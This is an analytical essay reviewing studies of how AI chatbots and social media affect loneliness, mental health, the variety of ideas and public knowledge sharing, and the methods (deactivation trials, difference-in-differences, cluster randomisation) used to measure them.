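The trial did not isolate the effect of talking to a human. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a third of them later exchanged contact details. A fellow student may become a friend or invite the participant to a party, which a chatbot cannot do. This makes texting a student a better remedy, but it also gave the human partners an advantage in the comparison.

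Sam's failure to beat the diary is weaker evidence. With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from Sam. Most students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks chatbots could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

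A much larger French trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov puts the number of participants at 12,365 and adds that those who had the daily conversations still rated the conversations as pleasant.

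*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the researchers' plan for the trial, set out opposite predictions in advance. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their worries or encourage them to dwell on their problems, and it might give them confidence to see friends or replace those friends. Since the plan allowed for either result, the researchers are less likely to have gone looking for harm afterwards. They planned for about 4,000 people per group to remain at the end, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. But a trial that sensitive can produce a statistically significant result that few people would notice in their own lives.

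It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. The instructions asked people to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, which might make some people unhappy even if they did it in a diary. A third group that kept a daily diary, as in the student trial, would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily reflection. The participants also talked about personal matters because a researcher asked them to, so the result does not apply to people who choose when they need a chatbot's company.

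### Two weeks without AI

Most ChatGPT users do not treat it as a companion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary users by taking AI away from them, as economists had earlier done with Facebook and Instagram. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had used it for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

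About 84% of the participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The two-week group also had more in-person contact with people (0.18 SD) and felt more social support (0.10 SD). They did not work significantly more or less, and their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

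Zhao and colleagues think that an assistant can replace small exchanges with other people. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But only 7.7% of the written answers about social life mentioned turning to people for things AI would otherwise have provided, and 42% described little or no change. An exploratory analysis suggested that spending more time with people, and being more satisfied with that time, explained part of the fall in loneliness, but the study did not randomise how much each person socialised.

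An effect of 0.10 SD is modest, but it would matter if it held for all users. On the loneliness scale, 2.3% of people score above a worrying threshold. A fall of 0.10 SD for everyone would reduce that share to 1.8%, or about 490,000 fewer people among 100 million users.

The estimate is imprecise, however. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the effect they found. Repeated surveys made the study more sensitive than a single comparison, but the published result still implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. An estimate below about 0.09 SD would not have been statistically significant, so a study like this one could detect a true effect of 0.05 SD only by overestimating it.

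More people dropped out of the one-day group, which is unusual because the two-week group had the harder task. About 86% of the two-week group completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for staying off AI may explain the difference, since it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

Unequal dropout matters if the missing people differ from those who stayed. Suppose the one-day group had also kept 86% of its members. The additional people would make up about 13.5% of those who remained. Their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than the rest of the group's to eliminate the effect, which seems unlikely. But a difference of just 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for missing answers, assuming that the information they had recorded could account for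 who dropped out.

Some participants also used AI when they had been told not to. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied. This probably made the effect look smaller. If those who didn't comply gained nothing from the trial, the effect on those who did would be about 0.12 SD. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but they relied on participants to report honestly whether they used other assistants on their phones.

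The main analysis also differed from the one the researchers had registered in advance. They had planned to compare the groups at the final survey, adjusting for answers at the start. Instead they used every survey during the two weeks and adjusted for demographic differences. They had good reason to, since more measurements reduce noise, and they report that a version of the planned comparison gave results of similar size and direction. But the result was so close to the significance threshold that a similar estimate with a wider margin of error could easily miss it. The researchers had also registered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, and did not correct for testing both. Only the loneliness prediction held up.

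Participants knew how long they had given up AI, and people who have just made an effort may want to believe it did them good. The one-day break for the comparison group was meant to reduce this problem, but one day takes much less effort than two weeks. The follow-up also gives reason to be careful with self-reports. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, by 0.43 SD, but usage records from 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time on ChatGPT. Either people misjudged their own use, or the records covered too few people and products to show a real change.

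OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis. It also had a part in the 2025 trial, so it has twice supported research into whether its main product harms people's social lives. Both studies came after hundreds of millions of people had started using the product.

### Giving up a habit and never starting one

It is tempting to read the deactivation result backwards and conclude that starting to use ChatGPT makes people 0.10 SD lonelier. This would follow only if people returned to their old lives as soon as they stopped. Let a be the effect of current use on loneliness, b the effect of lasting changes that past use has caused, such as friendships that have lapsed, and w the effect of the break itself. Then

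long-term effect of starting = a + b

effect of a two-week break = −a + w

A two-week break from AI removes a but is too short to repair much of b, so the study can understate the harm of years of use. Work may also pile up and make the break unpleasant, which would make w positive and hide some of the benefit of stopping. Or people may make a special effort to see friends during the break, which would make w negative and lead the study to exaggerate the harm of ordinary use.

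Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group, which suggests that loneliness depends on more than current AI use. If only current use mattered, the difference should have disappeared, provided both groups had gone back to using AI equally. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had renewed. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up, and the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect had grown.

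The break also had a larger effect on people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. However, people chose when to open their accounts, so early users may differ from later ones in many other ways.

A break also affects one person at a time. Someone who gives up AI still has friends and colleagues who use it. If a whole office stopped, people might turn to each other much more. A trial that assigns individuals to take a break cannot measure this effect, which is a form of interference.

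The participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would refuse probably benefit more from it, and some may depend on it for company or help with a disability. The trial provides little evidence about what they would lose without it.

The French trial avoids some of these problems because the researchers asked people to talk to AI more, and they too found that AI increased loneliness. The agreement between the two trials is the best evidence so far of a harmful effect. But the trials do not directly confirm each other, since the French participants discussed their feelings and the Americans mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The French researchers also did not require people to be new to AI, so they measured the effect of additional personal use rather than of a first encounter.

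Zhao and colleagues expect researchers to rely more on deactivation experiments as first-time users become scarce. These experiments will be least informative about people who have used chatbots since childhood. An adult who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks can go back to asking a colleague for help, but a teenager who has always asked a chatbot may never have formed that habit.

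## Shared knowledge and the variety of ideas

The trials of chatbots and loneliness looked for harm by questioning each participant. This method can't detect a harm that exists only across a group. If a model gives thousands of people the same good idea, each of them is better off, but the group has a smaller variety of ideas.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned about 300 people to write very short stories alone or with either one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4, then asked other people to rate the stories. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), access to AI ideas made the stories more novel and useful, with the largest gains for the least creative writers. It also made the stories more similar to each other.

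Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the lists' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose there were only two, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about love. A sea story with some romance (0.8, 0.6) and a romance with some sailing (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96. A pure sea story (1, 0) and a pure romance (0, 1) would have a similarity of zero. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the others from the same group of writers, so the result describes the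 group and doesn't measure how good any one story is.

Other studies found similar effects. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. In a crowdsourcing contest, people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while those working with AI proposed more feasible and valuable ones. The pattern extends beyond language models. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with feedback from AI analysis tools but converged on similar openings.

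Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old, and the effect may depend on how people use them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment by having a model write 300 plots as ten different characters. It concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up, and that designers can build variety in. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. Those studies show that AI can reduce variety, but they give little idea of how much late-2026 models reduce it in ordinary use.

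*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) discusses how a developer could look for this effect before a release. An A/B test like OpenAI's in April 2025 would miss it, because ratings and usage can improve while variety falls.

### More papers, narrower topics

A shortage of different stories may not matter much, but it would matter more if scientists stopped exploring some questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to judge from titles and abstracts whether a paper used AI. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total, and agreed well with human experts on a test sample.

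Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used an embedding of 768 numbers to place each paper in a space where papers on related topics lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered, which they call its knowledge extent. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Engagement was also 22% lower among papers that cited the same AI paper than among papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

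The career figures have a selection problem because scientists choose whether to use AI. Ambitious researchers in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner, and would probably have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept they could not fully establish cause and effect.

Selection also complicates the finding about topics. AI works best where data are plentiful, and the researchers found that AI papers cluster in those areas. AI papers could therefore cover a narrower range of topics even if no scientist had abandoned a topic because of AI. Some of the clustering may also come from the shared vocabulary of AI methods, which could make a paper on neural networks for rocks appear closer to one on neural networks for proteins than their subjects justify.

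Hao and colleagues say that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison shows only that AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers. Research as a whole would become narrower only if scientists wrote these papers instead of others on more scattered topics, rather than in addition to them. Researchers could test this by tracking scientists' choice of topics before and after they adopt AI, and comparing them with similar scientists who don't. Most of the data also predate chatbots, and the results for the period since 2023 are preliminary.

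### The decline of Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers ask questions in public, volunteers answer them, and anyone can search the answers later. A chatbot usually answers faster, but only the person who asked sees the answer.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. But activity had been falling since 2016, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT.

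They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. For example, if posts fell by a third on Stack Overflow and by 11% on the other sites, Stack Overflow would have 75% of the posts expected from the others' trend (0.67 ÷ 0.89).

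After six months the relative fall was about 25%. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites as well. The estimate depends on the assumption that all five sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had during the previous year.

Activity has since almost stopped. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives these counts from Stack Overflow's public database:

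| Period | New questions |
|---|---:|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, so the true decline is probably steeper. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators. Repeating the 2024 comparison now would not separate the causes, because AI has become good at mathematics and the mathematics sites are no longer a fair control.

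The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while automated crawlers increased total visits. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that growth in views and edits stagnated, especially for content that AI can easily provide. A fall in readers could eventually leave Wikipedia with fewer editors, although it removes no articles. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study that found no effect of ChatGPT on Reddit, so people have not simply lost interest in talking online.

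### Repeated questions or lost knowledge

The public has lost very little if people have only stopped repeating common questions, such as how to reverse a list. A study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li supports this view. They called a question novel if its combination of subject tags had never appeared before. According to Knowledge at Wharton, ChatGPT's release reduced questions on existing topics by 13.4%, about 10,700 a month, and increased novel ones by 3.9%, about 1,700 a month.

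The 2024 study found signs that the decline went beyond poor questions and beginners. Posts received about as many upvotes and downvotes as before, whereas the average score should have risen if only poor questions had disappeared. Experts and beginners had both posted less.

Both studies stop in 2023. Han and colleagues continued to November 2025 and used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Over the same period, the volume of questions on 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below its earlier trend. For every 100 questions that the trend predicted, 15 of them advanced, only 20 appeared, about 11 of them advanced. So although their share rose, the number of advanced questions fell roughly a quarter below the trend, assuming that other languages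 resembled Python.

By July 2026, there was little doubt that advanced questions had declined. The site received 1,442 questions that month, compared with an average of 111,000 a month in 2022. If 15% of the 2022 questions were advanced, the site received nearly 17,000 advanced questions a month that year. Even if every question in July 2026 was advanced, the number had fallen by more than 90%.

But people who no longer post a question on Stack Overflow may still get an answer from an AI model. Today's models can solve many advanced problems, and the person asking may well be better served than before. The loss falls on people who would have found the answer by searching, and on developers who would have trained later models on it. That loss may be small if models can learn as much from manuals and published code. The site's archive of about 24 million questions also remains online. *Coding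 Alone?*, a study of GitHub, found that developers' output had become less closely tied to their participation in public discussion there. It does not establish whether other channels have made up for the decline.

A more direct test would use software libraries released since 2024, which have few public questions and answers. If programmers with AI take longer to solve problems with these libraries than programmers took in 2022 with libraries that were equally new at the time, something valuable has probably been lost. If they are faster, the archive was useful only as a way to solve problems, and AI is now a better way to do that.

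### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

On 11 September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the subject (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

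Twenty-five Fields medallists argue that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 sets out their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). A famous problem serves as a landmark because solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then explain in talks, simplify and eventually teach to students. If companies produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems rises without a matching gain in understanding. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores, whose argument Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed, had a similar fear. The medallists also complain that companies rush out results without properly crediting earlier work, and they worry about students, who become researchers by struggling with problems.

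The solutions are still a large gain. When a computer has checked every step of a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem at once and build on it, even if nobody yet understands why it holds. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages. It may take a group of people to work out what an AI proof means, as it has with human proofs. Computer checking could also relieve journal editors, who according to Scientific American receive more AI proofs than they can vet, but they would still have to judge whether a result is interesting and gives due credit.

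In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but blames mathematicians for rewarding results. Universities judged young researchers by their publication lists long before AI could write a proof. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers did not, and explained why in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026).

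The medallists know well how mathematical ideas spread, but their warning is a judgment, and no one has yet measured the loss. Researchers could count how often later papers use an AI proof's method, not only its result, and compare this with human proofs of similar importance. They could also record how long each kind of proof takes to reach a textbook. Both measurements would take years, while companies can count solved problems the same day.

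### How an A/B test can mislead

Suppose 1,000 writers each invent their own plot, and readers rate every story 6 out of 10. A company gives a random half of the writers an assistant that suggests the same 20 plots to each of them, and readers rate the assisted stories 7.

| Stage | Rating with assistant | Rating without | Different plots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the test | – | 6 | 1,000 |
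| During the A/B test | 7 | 6 | 520 |
| After the full launch | 7 | – | 20 |

In the test, every writer with the assistant gains a point and nobody in the comparison group loses one. The company launches the assistant, and 98% of the plots disappear. The test was sound, but the company did not measure variety. It could have found the loss by counting the plots in each group, 20 with the assistant and 500 without it, just as Doshi and Hauser compared similarity within groups.

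Interference, where one person's use changes other people's results, is a harder problem because it also distorts the outcomes that a company does measure. Imagine 1,000 programmers who help each other on a forum and solve 70% of their problems. Half get a chatbot, solve 80% and stop visiting the forum. The other half find fewer people to answer their questions and solve only 60%.

The A/B test shows an advantage of 20 percentage points for the chatbot, yet the average programmer still solves 70% of problems, the same as before. Half of the apparent benefit comes from harm to the comparison group. A full launch might still be worthwhile, since everyone would then solve 80%, but only if the chatbot stayed as good without new forum answers to learn from.

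*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, through recommendation algorithms. These learn from everyone's behaviour, so one person's use can change what others see, and even people who never open a chatbot have some exposure to AI. Such interference can also hide a harm. If writers without the assistant read the assisted stories and start to imitate them, variety falls in both groups and the difference between them shrinks.

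### Randomising schools, regions and communities

Researchers can deal with much of this by randomising whole groups, giving an AI tool to some schools, regions or online communities and not to others. They then compare outcomes for everyone in the two sets of groups, including people who never used the tool. In the forum example, communities where half the members had the chatbot would average 70%, the same as communities without it, so this comparison would not show the 20-point advantage. Researchers can also vary the share of members who get the tool, such as none, half or all, to see how the effects on users and non-users change as a product spreads.

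The price is a much larger study, because members of a group resemble each other, as teams of programmers do. The number of participants has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With schools of 500 pupils and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 11. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, each arm then needs some 17,600 pupils in 36 schools instead of 1,600 pupils. For an outcome such as the variety of pupils' ideas, each school supplies a single number. By Lehr's formula, detecting a difference of 0.5 SD between schools would then take 64 schools per arm.

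The groups must also be reasonably separate. Pupils in a comparison school can use a chatbot at home, and programmers in every region use the same Stack Overflow. When researchers cannot randomise, they can compare groups before and after a launch, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did, but they need some groups that the product has hardly reached.

A developer could create such groups on purpose. If it planned to launch a product country by country, it could choose the order at random and start measuring before the first launch. Countries with different languages would suit this best, because their forums and reference sites overlap least. Users in the last countries would wait a few months longer for the product, and the delay would have to be long enough for the effect to appear.

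## Social media: harms studied after a billion people had joined

Between 2004 and 2006 Facebook opened to American colleges in batches. An AI developer could stagger a launch in a similar way to measure effects on whole communities, although nobody at Facebook intended the batches as research. Three economists later used Facebook's launch dates to estimate how the site had affected students' mental health, and published the result in November 2022, more than 18 years after the first launch.

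Facebook had figures on its use much sooner. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) includes some of the early ones. In September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. By early 2006, almost three-quarters of users were logging in daily, and the average across all users was six logins a day. A website records such figures automatically, and they matter to a company that sells advertising. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, reports its daily users and advertising revenue to investors every quarter, but it has no regular figure for how depressed or lonely its users are.

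The share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Facebook alone passed a billion monthly users in 2012. Economists who searched for experiments in which people gave up social media for a week or more found none from before 2016.

### Opening one batch of colleges at a time

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted the general public in September 2006. Until then, students could join only with an email address from a college on its list. The company expanded gradually because it had few servers, wanted to seem exclusive and wanted users to know each other offline.

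Braghieri and colleagues first had to establish when each college got access to Facebook. Earlier studies had published dates for the first 100. For another 675, they used old copies of Facebook's front page, which then listed the colleges that had joined, from an internet archive called the Wayback Machine. The copies were a day and a half apart on average, so the dates are accurate to within about two days.

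The economists measured mental health with the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly student survey that used the same questions from spring 2000 to spring 2008 and drew more than 430,000 responses. The association that runs the survey matched the launch dates to its records and removed the colleges' identities. The economists combined the answers to all the questions about recent mental health, such as how often a student had felt too depressed to function, into a single index measured in standard deviations.

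They compared changes across colleges, using the difference-in-differences method that other researchers applied to Stack Overflow. In simplified form, their model is

Y = α + δ + β·F + ε

Y is a student's score on the index, and a higher score means worse mental health. α captures lasting differences between colleges, δ captures changes that affect all colleges in the same semester, and ε is everything else. F is 1 if the college had Facebook when the student answered and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of Facebook's arrival. If the index rose by 0.10 at a college that got Facebook between two surveys and by 0.02 at one that still didn't have it, the estimate of β would be 0.08.

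The actual estimate was 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15, which is wide for an analysis of 360,000 responses. If those responses had been independent and half had come from colleges with Facebook, the standard error would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.033. But Facebook reached whole colleges at once, so the precision of the estimate depends far more on the number of colleges than on the number of students, as in a trial that randomises schools.

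The method works only if mental health at the early and late colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. The early colleges were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. That gap would bias the result only if it would have changed without Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that it was widening before Facebook arrived, and the estimate fell only to 0.077 when they allowed each batch of colleges its own trend. They also compared students at the same college who answered the same survey but had started college in different years, and those with longer exposure to Facebook had worse mental health.

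An effect of 0.085 SD is about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The economists calculate that it would raise the number of students over the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire from 25 to 27 in every 100. Eating disorders hardly changed. Among the students most at risk because of characteristics such as age and sex, diagnoses of depression, therapy and antidepressant use all rose significantly. This makes it less likely that students had merely become more willing to report feeling sad.

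The harm seems to have come from students comparing themselves with others. It was larger for those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, who might have felt left out when they saw what others were doing. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This estimate is much less reliable than the 0.085, because they assume that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with use, although their own results suggest that it did. The site also changed a great deal. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that early Facebook had profiles and friends but no feed and no general photo sharing. The US Surgeon General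 nevertheless cited the college study in an advisory on social media and young people.

The slowness of the harm does not explain most of the 18 years between launch and publication. The last survey the economists used took place in spring 2008, so the data needed for the main comparison existed 14 years before the paper came out. Some of their statistical checks are recent, but the basic method is older, and nobody had used it to combine the launch dates with the health survey.

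### Paying people to leave

Unlike the college study, which measured the effect of Facebook's arrival, deactivation experiments measure the effect of leaving it. Researchers have since used such experiments to study AI assistants. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists compared about 1,600 people, some of whom they paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were somewhat happier and less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. Their answers on whether they had felt depressed in the past month improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

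Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same economists led a much larger study with Meta's cooperation, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week. This shorter break served the same purpose as the comparison group's one-day break in the later ChatGPT study.

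At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 SD. By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people per group, and the six-week Facebook group had about 4,800 at the end. Staying off Instagram improved the index by 0.041 SD. That result was significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test, most of them political (p = 0.14). Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made this point in response to an enthusiastic X post about the study.

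Either effect would be hard for one person to notice. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, a typical psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations.

Small experiments had suggested larger benefits. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials with breaks of at least a week, and the weighted average of their results was 0.11 SD. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from one of the smallest trials, with 140 people. A trial with 70 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 SD or larger, so this one may well have overestimated the benefit.

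The 2020 experiment may also understate the effects of social media as a whole. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only about 9 fewer on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram mostly with their competitors, such as TikTok and YouTube. Students in 2004 had few such alternatives, which could be one reason the college study found a larger effect.

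Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who did had agreed to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People who rely on it for their business or to keep in touch with distant relatives would probably have refused.

The effect on news knowledge was less clear than in 2018. In a 2024 companion paper on the political effects of the same experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook had no significant effect on their overall knowledge index. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation. If so, people get both news and misinformation from Facebook, and a single knowledge score can hide both effects.

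### The argument over teenagers

Both kinds of study dealt with adults or college students, but the fiercest argument is about younger teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt sets out one side in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic in Teen Girls* (2023). Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge emphasise that young Americans' mental health began to deteriorate as social media spread. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018.

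Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists in Britain, are the best-known sceptics. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. With a colleague, they also followed British adolescents from year to year and found that changes in social media use and in life satisfaction predicted each other only weakly. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's case in *Nature* (*The great rewiring*, 2024), argues that the associations are small and mixed, and may arise because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently.

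Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a small number. If two equal groups differ by d standard deviations, the share of variation that group membership explains is

d² / (d² + 4)

By this formula, the 0.085 SD from the college study corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variation in students' mental health. The same effect sounds negligible as a share of variation but serious as two more depressed students in every 100. The sceptics' best-known figure, 0.4%, corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 SD between two equal groups, which is larger than the effect in either the college study or the 2020 experiment. It is therefore compatible with a harm of the size that Braghieri and colleagues found, though it is evidence against the idea that differences in technology use explain most of the differences in teenagers' well-being.

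The sides also differ on what surveys can show. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to the participants in their experiment and compared the two sets of results. The survey estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens the case for harm wherever it depends on heavy users being unhappier, and it equally weakens the argument that the effect must be small because the association is weak.

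An average can also hide opposite effects. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use went with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little change for the rest. If these differences are real, researchers could agree on a small average effect and still disagree about whether to protect the children who fare badly. The most suggestive experimental result is that leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice as much as in any other group. However, Allcott and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the evidence that the four groups differed fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

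It is also unclear whether the harm comes from using social media or from living among people who use it. Deactivation experiments, which remove one person at a time, miss any harm from living among users. The college study should have captured that harm too, because Facebook reached everyone on a campus together. But Facebook's arrival raised severe depression by 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD improvement in feeling depressed when individuals deactivated their accounts in 2018. Braghieri and colleagues take the similarity as a hint that the harm came mainly from direct use, though they warn that the two studies differ in many ways. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with whole classes of 13-year-olds.

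### The experiment Meta stopped

Meta had run a deactivation study of its own, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Lawyers for American school districts described it in a court filing in November 2025. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in a Reuters report (Carrier Management, 2025). The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work, attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company and told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

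Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better when they give it up, whatever its actual effect on them. In a statement quoted by LegalReader, Stone said that Mercury was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome these expectation effects, and that it had failed. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

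The scientific objection is reasonable and applies to some extent to every deactivation experiment, but it is also a reason to run a better study. In the same year, Meta took part in the 2020 election experiment, which reduced the problem by having the comparison group deactivate too. That study later found a small improvement of the kind Mercury had reported.

Mercury's results would have added little to the published science, since the 2018 experiment had already pointed the same way. The Reuters report gives neither a sample size nor an effect size, and the documents were not public at the time. The case matters more for what it suggests about Meta's decision, because if the filing is right, Meta had measured a widely spread harm and did not act on it. The same filing alleges that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might have slowed its growth, which Meta disputes. Holmstrom and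 Milgrom's model would predict similar behaviour in a company that rewards its staff for growth.

### The trials of 2026

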